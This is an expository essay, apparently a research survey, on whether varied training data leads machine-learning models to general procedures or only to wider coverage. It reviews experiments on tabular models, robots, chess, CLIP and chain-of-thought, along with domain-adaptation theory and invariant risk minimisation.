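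To produce a general procedure, the training tasks must differ enough that no shortcut works for all of them, however many tasks there are. If the tasks are multiplying by 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, the learner can do all nine by multiplying by the first digit and putting a zero on the end. This is simpler than long multiplication, but it gives the wrong answer for 37. If 100 and 200 are added to the tasks, the learner can keep the shortcut and put a second zero on the end for those two, but no similar adjustment works for 37.

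The argument also does not establish how widely the shared method applies. A version of long multiplication that stops after two digits requires no more resources than the full version and fits all the two-digit tasks equally well, but it fails on three-digit numbers such as 123. The argument therefore gives reason to expect some shared method, but not necessarily the most general one. It further assumes that training can find the method, which a process that adjusts a network's weights in small steps may not do.

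### Counting tasks instead of examples

Another argument for the view comes from ordinary learning theory. The Occam bound limits a rule's error on new examples from the same source as the training examples. Its derivation allows an example to be a whole task, such as tidying one particular home, and an error to be a task that the learned method fails. If the training tasks are drawn independently from some source of tasks, the bound applies to new tasks from that source, with n as the number of training tasks.

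Whether a new home counts as out of distribution then depends on how we describe the source. If the source is pictures of the training homes, a home the robot has never entered is out of distribution. If the source is a process that picks homes at random from a city, the new home is in distribution, just as a new reading at 0.37 was for the physicist. Generalising to it is then same-distribution generalisation, at the level of homes rather than pictures.

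This is a reason to count tasks rather than hours of data. For a method that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the formula needs about 35,000 tasks to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on new tasks is within 10 percentage points of the rate on training tasks. With 104 tasks it guarantees nothing, and a million more examples from the same 104 tasks would not change that. Real systems can do much better than the formula guarantees.

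The guarantee covers only tasks drawn at random from the same source as the training tasks. If that source is a process that picks homes, the guarantee does not cover a hospital ward. It also does not apply when a team films in whichever kitchens will let it in, because the team is not sampling at random from any well-defined source.

### Thousands of tasks from one table

To test these arguments, an experiment has to change the variety of the training data and nothing else. This is difficult because adding tasks usually adds data. Adding tasks also raises the chance that the training set contains something close to the test, and that similarity, rather than variety, may then explain the improvement.

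Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, found a way to vary the number of tasks without changing the data. They study models that receive a table in which some rows have labels and predict the labels of the others. This is in-context learning, since the model's weights do not change. To make a training task, the researchers choose one column to predict and some of the other columns as inputs, so a single table yields many tasks. Ten columns give up to 5,120 combinations, and twenty give more than ten million.

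In one experiment, researchers kept the rows and columns of a table fixed and varied the number of tasks the model could train on. With five tasks, the model did barely better than guessing on new tables. With tens of thousands, it did well, and the pattern was the same for all the tables in the experiment. The researchers concluded that the number of tasks was the main factor in transfer to new tables. But adding tasks from the same table almost inevitably makes the set more varied, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more varied tasks.

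The training data's relevance to the task does not seem to explain the result. Shaheen and colleagues trained 88 models, each on a single table, and tested them on 107 other tables. The models did no better on tables from their own subject area than on the rest. One model, trained only on the pixel values of handwritten digits, predicted house prices in California well.

The researchers also trained models on a collection of 1,732 tables. Removing 197 exact duplicates made no measurable difference, as expected if repeated data add little. Keeping only the 607 tables with at least 30 columns made predictions worse, although these tables offer the most tasks each. This is weaker evidence that variety matters, because the restriction also removed a lot of data.

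The models appear to have learned a method for using examples. Shaheen and colleagues argue that a model looks for labelled rows similar to the one in question and combines their labels, much as the nearest-neighbour algorithm does. In one test, they gave each of the 88 models unlabelled rows along with labelled copies of them. The models that recovered the labels best were mostly those that did best on new tables, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers then restricted the models to a simpler, symmetric comparison between rows. This barely reduced performance when the models trained on many tables, and it improved performance with tables from which the original design had learned little.

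Shaheen and colleagues cannot rule out other mechanisms, but a single method that needs few resources and works across unrelated tables is what one would expect if the capacity argument is right. They also take their results as evidence against the common explanation that new tables must fall within the range of the training tables. However, the method depends on the new table. The digit-trained model gets all its information about Californian house prices from the labelled rows it receives, so it has little basis for a prediction when none of those rows resembles the house in question.

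### Training for longer

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, tested whether training longer can make up for having only a few tasks. They used an artificial language with 100 "facts", each a pair of symbols in which the first should lead to the second, and 10 templates that surround the facts with filler symbols. Templates can differ in the statistical pattern of the filler, the positions of the two fact symbols, or both.

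The researchers varied how many of the ten templates each fact appeared in during training, from one to nine. Each fact and each template appeared about equally often at every setting, so only the range of combinations changed. They then tested known facts in known templates that had not appeared together. This design controls for the amount of data better than most, and keeps the tested facts and templates equally familiar across settings.

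When the facts' positions varied between templates and each fact appeared in only one or two templates, a small transformer recalled the facts almost perfectly in familiar combinations but made severe errors in new ones. These errors remained after 30,000 training steps. In the language where every template put the facts in the same positions, low variety only slightly delayed learning.

The most varied data took longer to learn, so after 3,000 training steps the models trained on an intermediate amount of variety did best. By 16,000 steps, the high-variety models had caught up.

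The network that failed had enough capacity to generalise, since it reached the general solution when its data were more varied. That solution would also have fitted the low-variety data perfectly. To find the cause of the failures, Behnia and colleagues took a model trained with each fact in nine templates, froze everything except its final layer, and retrained that layer with each fact in only one template. The model still generalised perfectly, but its performance fell when they let the rest of the network keep training on the low-variety data too. In these experiments, variety mattered because it steered training towards a solution that separates facts from templates, not because it filled up the network's memory. This mechanism differs from the one in the multiplication example, though both lead to a shared method.

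Learning more tasks at once can also hurt generalisation. In the viewpoint experiments that Zewe reports, networks trained to identify objects and viewpoints together did worse on unseen combinations than networks trained separately for each task. The researchers were so surprised by this that they first suspected a bug. Separate training produced more neurons that specialised in either objects or viewpoints.

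### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

In robotics, the amount and variety of training data often grow together. Physical Intelligence, for example, says its models can transfer skills from human data to robots because of an increase in "the quantity and diversity" of robot data. That result cannot show which of the two mattered.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports tests of robots trained on single tasks, such as pouring water or placing a computer mouse on its mat. People demonstrated each task with a hand-held gripper in up to 32 places, and the researchers tested the robots in eight others. Scores rose with the number of places even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. With 32 places, a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per place, robots succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks. But this success depended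 on the system's visual network having already trained on a separate image collection. Without that pretraining, the score for pouring fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

*π0.5* (2025) describes a similar experiment that Physical Intelligence ran with household robots. Researchers trained versions of a model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and set the length of training so that each version used the same number of distinct samples. They tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms on four chores, including putting dishes in the sink and making a bed. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms, as one would expect from the tasks-as-examples argument if a new home is an ordinary draw.

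Here too, the model had learned from other robots, laboratory tasks and web data as well as from the 104 locations. Without these other sources, both this model and the version trained on the test rooms did much worse. The chores were familiar, so the experiment tested generalisation to new rooms but not to new tasks. When the researchers asked for specific objects, adding locations improved performance more slowly for kinds of object absent from the robot's training than for familiar kinds.

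In *RoboGene*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the tasks themselves. Their program uses a language model to propose robot tasks and steers it towards the objects, skills and settings used least so far. They compared 300 of these tasks with 300 designed by people and 300 from each of two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every task had 15 demonstrations, so each set contained the same amount of data.

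After pretraining on one of the four sets, a robot model received 50 demonstrations of each of five new two-armed tasks, such as hanging cups. It was then tested on each task in 300 trials with new objects, backgrounds, clutter, lighting or instructions. The model pretrained on RoboGene's tasks succeeded 40.2% of the time on average, compared with 19.0% for the human-designed tasks, 17.8% for Gemini's and 15.8% for GPT-4o's. It had the highest success rate on all five tasks, ranging from 21% to 67%.

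The RoboGene set was more varied. Simple picking and placing made up more than 40% of the human-designed tasks, while none of RoboGene's most common skills reached 5%. But reviewers also rated its tasks as better suited to their type of robot, at 0.98 out of 1 compared with 0.83 for the human-designed ones. This may have mattered, since all five test tasks needed two arms. A wider range of skills is also more likely to include something close to hanging cups. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues switched off the part of the program that seeks variety, they reported the effect on the list of tasks, not on robots trained with it. So the 21-point gap is good evidence that the choice of tasks matters, but variety may not explain all of it.

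Ai and colleagues make the boldest claims about new tasks. Their model folded shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, about as well as expert human operators did when they first tried it by remote control. It had seen other robots fold laundry, so only the combination of robot and task was new, as with the facts and templates. With step-by-step verbal instructions, it also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. Their training data are so broad, they acknowledge, that it is hard to measure how new a test instruction is, and this makes generalisation harder to demonstrate.

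They also warn that variety can do harm. A model trained naively on demonstrations that differ in style and quality tends to average them, and the average of two good ways to grip a cup may be a bad one. They therefore labelled each demonstration with its speed, quality and any mistakes. Without these labels, the model did worse on every task in that comparison, so the benefit of varied data depended partly on people describing how the data varied.

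### Outplaying the training games

Earlier work on chess shows how variety in training data can let a model outperform the players it learned from at the same task. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, limiting each model's data to games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms the best of the experts who produced its data.

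The effect depends on how the models choose their moves. They assign each move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the most probable ones. At a temperature of 1, they play each move about as often as the players in their training data would. Near zero, they almost always play the most probable move. The models surpassed the players in their training data only at low temperatures.

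To see why, suppose three players each know the best move in a different third of positions, and otherwise pick at random from ten moves. Each finds the best move 40% of the time. In any position, one player knows the answer and two are guessing, so averaged over the three, the best move has a probability of 40% and every other move about 7%. A model that reproduces these probabilities is right 40% of the time, the same as each player, while a model that always picks the most probable move is right every time.

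Sampling at low temperature works like a majority vote, which cancels out the players' errors only if they differ. If all three players fall for the same trap, that mistake becomes the most probable move and the model plays it every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety in the games with higher rating limits. They suggest that this is why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. The two models that did outperform their training players reached only about 1500, so another possible reason is that a network of this size, which is given a list of moves but no board, cannot play much better than that whatever it trains on.

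The researchers describe the effect as the removal of errors and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert cannot. Their theory assumes that the model faces the same conditions in testing as in training. In the example with three players, somebody in the training data already knew the best move in every position.

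## The view that variety only enlarges the region the learner covers

Sceptics can accept almost every result in favour of varied training and still deny that such training produces a general procedure. They hold that a trained model is reliable only near its training examples, and that more variety just means more inputs have a close match among those examples.

A very crude learner shows why this is plausible. Suppose the physicist writes a program that predicts the reading at any setting by repeating the one from the nearest setting she has measured. If the true relationship is y = x² and she has measured every tenth of a unit from 0 to 1, the program is never off by more than 0.1 within that range. At setting 3 it repeats the reading for 1, so it is off by 8. If she extends her measurements to 2, it is off by 5 at setting 3, and if she extends them to 3, it is exactly right there. The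 prediction at 3 improves each time, although nothing in the program corresponds to squaring.

We would therefore expect scores to rise with variety whether a program has learned a general procedure or only copies. A robot that does better in new homes after training in 104 locations may have learned how to handle kitchens in general, or it may just have seen a kitchen like each of the test kitchens. Similarly, most of what people ask a chatbot is close to something others have written about, so a model could satisfy most users most of the time without being good at anything far from its data.

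### Buying skill with data

Chollet made this suspicion precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined skill as how well a system performs a task, and argued that developers can raise it as much as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation.

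Suppose two programs each win 90% of their games at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. A tournament would rank them equally, but if a rule then changed, the first might need another 20 games to recover and the second might need millions. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure this difference by giving the solver only a few examples of each new rule.

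Varied training might itself make a system more efficient at learning, so the distinction does not settle whether variety can produce more than coverage. For example, training the table-prediction models on more tasks made them better at learning an unfamiliar task from labelled rows. A test of how quickly the models learned new tables revealed this improvement, and measuring their skill on the training tables would not have.

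The psychologist Gary Marcus has made a related complaint since the late 1990s. He trained simple neural networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. People who see 0010 copied as 0010 and 1010 as 1010 expect 0111 to be copied as 0111. Marcus's networks got the last digit wrong because they had learned that it was always 0. Each output digit has its own weights, so what the network learns about copying the other digits does not carry over to the last one, and training on more even numbers would not have helped.

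Adding some odd numbers would probably fix that failure, but on Marcus's view it would only enlarge the region the network covers. He concluded that a mind, or a machine that matches one, needs rules that apply to variables, such as "copy whatever digit is there". A network that used the same weights for every digit would have such a rule built in. His example is therefore strong evidence about one architecture but weaker evidence about what varied data can do for others.

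### Photographs and sketches

Much of the early argument about coverage concerned CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Most models trained on the ImageNet photographs lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test, while CLIP lost only 6. CLIP also did unusually well on images that differed from ImageNet's in other ways, such as sketches and objects seen from odd angles.

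To find out why, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, compared five possible causes: the number of images, their source, the captions in training, the text prompts in testing, and the training objective. They measured "effective robustness", which is a model's accuracy on the changed test minus the typical accuracy on that test of ImageNet models with the same score on the original test. If ImageNet models that score 75% usually drop to 63%, a model that drops from 75% to 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

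Earlier work had shown that training on a random fraction of the images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images could not explain CLIP's robustness. To test whether the captions did, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on these images with the text and another on the same images with the usual category labels, and the text added no robustness. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training images.

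However, a web collection is more diverse than ImageNet partly because it contains sketches, so a model trained on it may recognise sketches simply because it has seen many. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this explanation using LAION-400M, a public web collection. They found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a standard sketch test, compared with 0.04% for the ImageNet training set.

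They measured the similarity of two pictures by having a CLIP model convert each into a list of numbers, which they treated as a direction in space. The similarity is 1 if the directions are the same, and lower the further apart they point. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in the training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

A model that relied on coverage would show that pattern, but sketches without a close match may also be harder. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore found each test image's closest match in ImageNet, deleted every LAION picture that was closer to it than that match, and trained CLIP again on the rest. If closeness explained CLIP's advantage, the advantage should have largely disappeared. Performance fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so very similar training images could not be the main explanation.

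The deletion removed close matches to individual test pictures but left many other drawings and sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, instead separated the web pictures by style. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the researchers concluded that training examples in the test's own style explained a significant part of CLIP's performance. Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs sketches in its training data, though not a close match for each test sketch, and so generalises from some sketches to others within a style that the data cover.

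### Two operations on letters

With language models, much of the debate is about chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) wanted to know exactly what the training data contained, so they trained models from scratch on artificial tasks. The tasks use two operations on short strings of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. A task applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the final one.

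There are four ordered pairs of operations. The models got everything right when tested on a pair from the training data. When trained on three pairs and tested on the fourth, they got the whole chain right 0.01% of the time. When the test used an operation missing from the training data, they never got the whole chain right.

The models erred by repeating a familiar sequence and ignoring the instruction. If "rotate, rotate" was the missing pair, they did the first rotation correctly and then shifted. They would turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN, when the right answer is APPLE. Models trained only on "rotate, shift" and tested on "shift, rotate" wrote the wrong intermediate string every time but always got the right answer, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

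Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Inserting a meaningless symbol into the question hurt performance too. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of a missing pair to the training data, the models learned it quickly even though the examples made up only about 0.015% of the data. Sceptics can say that this only covers one more case, but by Chollet's standard it counts somewhat in the models' favour, since they acquired the new skill from very few examples.

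These experiments are good evidence that a model can perform two operations separately and still fail to combine them in a new way. They are weaker evidence about variety, because the models were trained on only three pairs of operations. When "rotate, rotate" was missing, every training task that began with a rotation continued with a shift, so the rule "after a rotation, shift" fitted all the data. The models may have failed because nothing in their training ruled out this shortcut, just as multiplying by 10, 20 and 30 does not require a learner to discover long multiplication.

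Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on test error that grows with the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. At a distance of 1, the bound is higher than the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing. A test on a missing pair is at a distance of 1. If the training strings have four letters, tests on five-letter and fifty-letter strings are both at a distance of 1 too. The theorem therefore does not show that performance declines gradually as inputs become less familiar.

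In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects to drawing conclusions about large reasoning models from this experiment. He argues that rotating letters is computation with one fixed path, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and backtracking after mistakes. He also thinks a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to be informative, and points out that people reason badly outside their own fields too.

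Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about size. They report similar patterns in models with up to 3 billion weights and in two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion, that they trained further on the letter tasks. But a large model given extra training on a few narrow tasks may behave narrowly on them, even if its earlier training lets it generalise more widely elsewhere. The comparison with people does not show that the models are reliable, because both could be unreliable far from their experience. Goedecke's first objection seems the strongest, because a model that can notice an error and try again has a way to recover that the letter models lacked.

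### Longer chains and new combinations

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) ran a similar experiment with more varied combinations. They further trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, to perform five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing or duplicating. Each training set contained about 5,000 individual steps, either as separate examples or joined into chains. The table gives the percentage of new chains that the model then got right.

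| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step each | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| Three steps each | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| Mixture of three and five steps | 100 | 98 | 94 | 90 |

Combining steps in training made a large difference when the number of steps was held constant. If the model in the first row had been equally reliable at every step, its 92% on three-step chains would imply about 77% on nine-step chains, but it scored 22%. One likely reason is that it had never trained on an instruction with more than one operation.

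Liang and colleagues also left one operation out of all the longer training chains, so that operation appeared only in one-step examples. The model still completed 67% to 87% of nine-step chains, depending on the operation. It is hard to explain this result by saying that the model repeated familiar sequences. A sceptic can answer that every step was familiar even though the chain was new, and Liang and colleagues' theorem supports this reading. The theorem bounds the error on the whole task using the errors on its steps, and it assumes that those steps come from the training distribution.

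Experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also suggest that models need some practice in combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that this method extended a model's ability from two-part arithmetic problems to problems with three to five parts. The method did not help if the model's earlier training had contained the separate skills but no combined problems, although the paper notes that another group got a more favourable result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on isolated skills was insufficient.

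Practice in combining some skills can make a model better at combining others. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), training on texts that combined up to three skills made models better at combining four or five other skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied puzzles in which a model must write an arithmetic expression with a given value. Training carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to expressions with new structures, though some structures stayed difficult. The models went beyond the combinations they had practised but first needed examples of combination, so these results fit neither extreme very well.

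### New agents and new kinds of work

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, compared two kinds of variety in one system. They trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools over many steps) would succeed at a task. For each new task, the network receives a few labelled attempts, typically four successes and four failures, and classifies another attempt as more like the successes or the failures.

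The attempts came from three language models on three benchmarks covering customer service, calling software functions and medical diagnosis. The researchers scored the network by how often it ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The network scored 0.795 on average when it trained on one language model's attempts and judged another's. Training on attempts by two models raised this to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 it reached on models it had trained on. Adding the second model also gave the network more attempts to learn from, but the number of training rounds and the underlying tasks stayed the same.

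Variety of benchmarks had much less effect. On medical diagnosis, the network scored 0.619 after training on customer service, 0.617 after training on function calls and 0.623 after training on both. An untrained network with random weights scored 0.678. Training on medical tasks brought the score to 0.793, so the benchmark was learnable. On the other two benchmarks as well, a network trained only on different benchmarks scored below the untrained one.

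The coverage view explains this pattern well. Different models attempting the same tasks probably produce similar records, so adding one model's records to the training data brings the next model's records closer to it. Customer service records don't bring medical interviews any closer, and learning from them seems to have discarded information that would have been useful. However, two benchmarks are few, and the table models did badly with five tasks but well with tens of thousands, so Gill and colleagues' result cannot show what a hundred benchmarks would do.

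### Deciding what counts as near

These experiments were possible because the researchers knew what the training data contained. Outsiders usually do not know this about the largest language models, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Even the developers could not read trillions of words to check whether they include a test question or something close to it. Test material in the training data, which researchers call contamination, can make recall look like generalisation.

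In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised systems for data such as tables, graphs and proteins. Where direct tests existed, he traced apparent equality between the two to contamination, unequal information, or computation outside the language model. In one case, a model predicted well from a few table rows, but the researchers could not rule out that it had memorised the benchmark. In another, changing only how the text described a graph changed a model's accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Rezaee selected the papers alone, which he lists as a limitation.

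Even with a complete list of the training data, researchers would still have to decide how to measure similarity. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured it with a CLIP model, and they were also testing CLIP models. If such a model represents a sketch badly, it may both misclassify the sketch and place it far from the training images it most resembles, which would account for some of the link between similarity and accuracy.

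The choice of measure can also make the coverage view impossible to refute. There are nearly 10²⁴ ways to pair two 12-digit numbers, so almost any such multiplication problem is new as a string of digits, even though every single-digit step in it is familiar. If a sceptic explains every success by saying that the training covered the steps, and every failure by saying that it did not cover the digits, no result could count against the view. The sceptic could treat a new mathematical proof the same way, since most of its steps will resemble steps in older proofs.

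Defenders of this view must choose a measure of distance from the training data before they see the results, or the view can't be tested. The view then predicts that new training data will help with a test only if they bring the training set closer to it. It also predicts that accuracy falls with distance among tasks of similar difficulty, but such a decline is weaker evidence, because a system with a general procedure can show it too if the more distant tasks take more steps and small errors accumulate.

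The physicist can try this on her data. Suppose she has readings at 0, 0.5 and 1 and takes another at −1. That setting is further from 3 than any of the others, so the copying program's answer at 3 stays the same. But a learner choosing between the parabola and the cubic can use this more distant reading to tell them apart, because the parabola gives 1 at −1 and the cubic gives −2. A reading of 1 can therefore change its prediction at 3 from 24 to 9.

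By this test, a second benchmark did not help with medical diagnosis, which supports the coverage view. The model that trained only on images of digits and then predicted house prices counts against the view. A defender could reply that the two tasks are close because both involve comparing rows of a table. That may be right, but a measure of closeness that puts handwriting near house prices makes the covered region very large, and the defender would have to say in advance which tables lie outside it.

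## The view that the learner must find what stays the same

On the coverage view, a test is hard if it lies far from the training data. Researchers who study cause and effect worry more that a relationship in the training data will stop holding in a new setting, even if the inputs look familiar. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

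More photographs of the same kind would not help. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that if shape and background predict the label equally well, the same data could belong to a task whose labels describe the background. But suppose grass appears behind 80% of the cows photographed in one country and 90% of those in another. The link between grass and cows varies by country, while a cow's shape is related to its label in the same way in both. A learner that compares the two countries can prefer this stable relation, even if the link with grass is stronger on average.

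To do this, the learner must know which photographs came from which country. Arjovsky and colleagues object to the common practice of shuffling data before splitting them into training and test sets. The people who prepared the MNIST digits, for example, mixed the writers so that both sets would be alike. Mixing them discarded the record of what changed from one writer to the next.

### The error of the best shared rule

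A theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, separates unfamiliar inputs from changed relationships. Suppose a learner has labelled examples from a source, such as book reviews marked positive or negative, and people want to use it on a target, such as reviews of clothes. For every rule in the hypothesis class,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

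The source error is how often the rule is wrong on the source. The distance d compares the source and target inputs without using their labels. Two rules in the class may disagree on a larger share of inputs in one domain than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. The error of the best shared rule, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

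The proof compares our rule with the best shared rule. If our rule is wrong on a target input, either the best shared rule is also wrong there or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on target inputs than on source inputs, and on source inputs they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Labelled source examples are enough to estimate the source error. Estimating d takes only unlabelled inputs, because one can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measure how well it does. But λ includes an error on the target, so estimating it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough target labels would not need to rely on the source. In their experiments with Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, they treated λ as negligible, since a classifier that recognises words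 of praise and complaint should work for any product. This assumption is reasonable for reviews, but unlabelled reviews could not confirm it.

λ can be large even if the source and target inputs look alike. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, construct an example that we can state with 100 settings of a dial, from 0 to 0.99. The source consists of the odd hundredths, all labelled "no", and the target of the even hundredths, all labelled "yes". Each rule in the class answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. Any stretch of the dial contains almost the same share of source points as of target points, so ½d is only 0.02. The rule "always no" makes no errors on the source and is wrong on the whole target. The bound permits this because λ is 0.98.

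No setting in this example has two different labels, so the correct answer for a given input never changes. This condition is called covariate shift and is often assumed. The same researchers prove that, without target labels, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and a small d, or under covariate shift and a small λ.

The coverage view is mainly about d. One can weight several sources so that their mixture resembles the target more closely than any single source does, and more varied sources make a close match more likely. The bound for several sources still contains the error of the best single rule for both the mixture and the target. People who look for stable relations focus on that error. In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) cite an empirical analysis which found this theory of little use for predicting how well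 real models generalise.

### Environments as samples

If a learner has data from many environments, it can treat each environment as a single example, as in the earlier argument about counting homes. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, study a process that draws n environments at random and then m examples from each. They compare the trained rule with the best rule in its class, judging both by their average error in new environments. For typical hypothesis classes, the gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as

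1/√(mn) + 1/√n.

With 100 environments and 1,000 examples from each, this sum is about 0.103. Collecting ten times as many examples from the same environments reduces it only to 0.101, while sampling ten times as many environments reduces it to 0.033.

This result is about empirical risk minimisation, or plain training, which pools all the examples and minimises the average error. Gouk and colleagues also prove that in the hardest cases no method can improve on this rate. They conclude that no general-purpose method can do substantially better than plain training in the settings they study.

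All those settings assume covariate shift, and the measure of success is an average over environments. Researchers who look for stable relations usually reject both. They expect what a clue indicates to change between environments, and they want to limit the error in the worst one. If cows stand on grass in 95 of 100 countries, using the grass to recognise them is sensible for someone who cares about the average country, but it could be disastrous in the other five.

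### The heater and the thermometer

Arjovsky and colleagues use a regression on two variables, X₁ and X₂, to show the conflict between average and worst-case performance. We can think of X₁ as a heater's setting, X₂ as a thermometer reading and Y, the variable to predict, as the room's temperature, all measured from their usual values. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. Each environment is a house with its own σ².

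The task is to predict Y from the heater setting, which differs from Y by noise of variance σ², and the thermometer reading, which differs from Y by noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction weights each in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so the heater setting gets a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the thermometer reading gets σ²/(σ² + 1).

| House | Weight on heater | Weight on thermometer | Mean squared error using both | Mean squared error using heater alone |
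|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² = 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10 |
| σ² = 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 |

If the learner uses only the heater, its best weight is 1 in both houses and in every other house where the heater warms the room in the same way. If it uses only the thermometer, its best weight is σ²/(σ² + ½), which changes from house to house. Stability alone is not enough, because the rule of always predicting the usual temperature is also stable but useless.

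Plain training on equal amounts of data from both houses gives a pooled rule with weights of about 0.06 on the heater and 0.94 on the thermometer. In a new house with σ² = 0.1, the pooled rule has a mean squared error of 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the heater rule. If the thermometer sticks at a million, the pooled rule is wrong by about 940,000 and the heater rule is unaffected.

In the training houses, however, the heater rule's error is between 11 and 21 times as large as the error from using both variables. Someone who expects every thermometer to work should use the thermometer. The heater rule is preferable only to someone who believes that the thermometer's usefulness might change and that the heater's effect will not.

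The data can support part of that belief if the houses differ in σ². With one house at σ² = 10, nothing suggests that the weights 0.09 and 0.91 are unstable, and a hundred more houses at σ² = 10 would not change that. Adding one house at σ² = 20 would suggest that the weights are unstable.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for training neural networks. They divide a network into a part that computes features from the input and a final rule that predicts from those features. The features must make the same final rule the best possible one in every training environment. IRM minimises total error among the networks that meet this condition.

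The condition is hard to enforce directly, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version multiplies the network's prediction f by a number w, fixed at 1, and calculates how quickly the error R in each environment would change if w moved. Training then minimises the sum over environments of

R(f) + c × (dR(wf)/dw at w = 1)²,

where the constant c sets the importance of stability. If stretching or shrinking the predictions would reduce the error in some environment, that environment adds a penalty.

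In the heating example, shrinking the pooled rule's predictions by about 1.5% would reduce the error in the first house, and stretching them by about 0.8% would reduce it in the second, so the pooled rule has a penalty. The only linear rules with no penalty in either house are the heater rule and the rule that always predicts the usual temperature. The heater rule has the smaller error, so IRM chooses it if c is large enough.

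The original guarantee that such a rule stays reliable in new environments is much narrower than the method. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), it applies to linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments a classifier needs. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while d "environmental" features relate to it differently in each environment. They assume the learner has unlimited data from each training environment.

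If everything is linear and there are more training environments than environmental features, IRM finds the best rule that uses only the stable features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and some rule that uses only environmental features has a lower training error than the best stable rule. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than there are training environments available.

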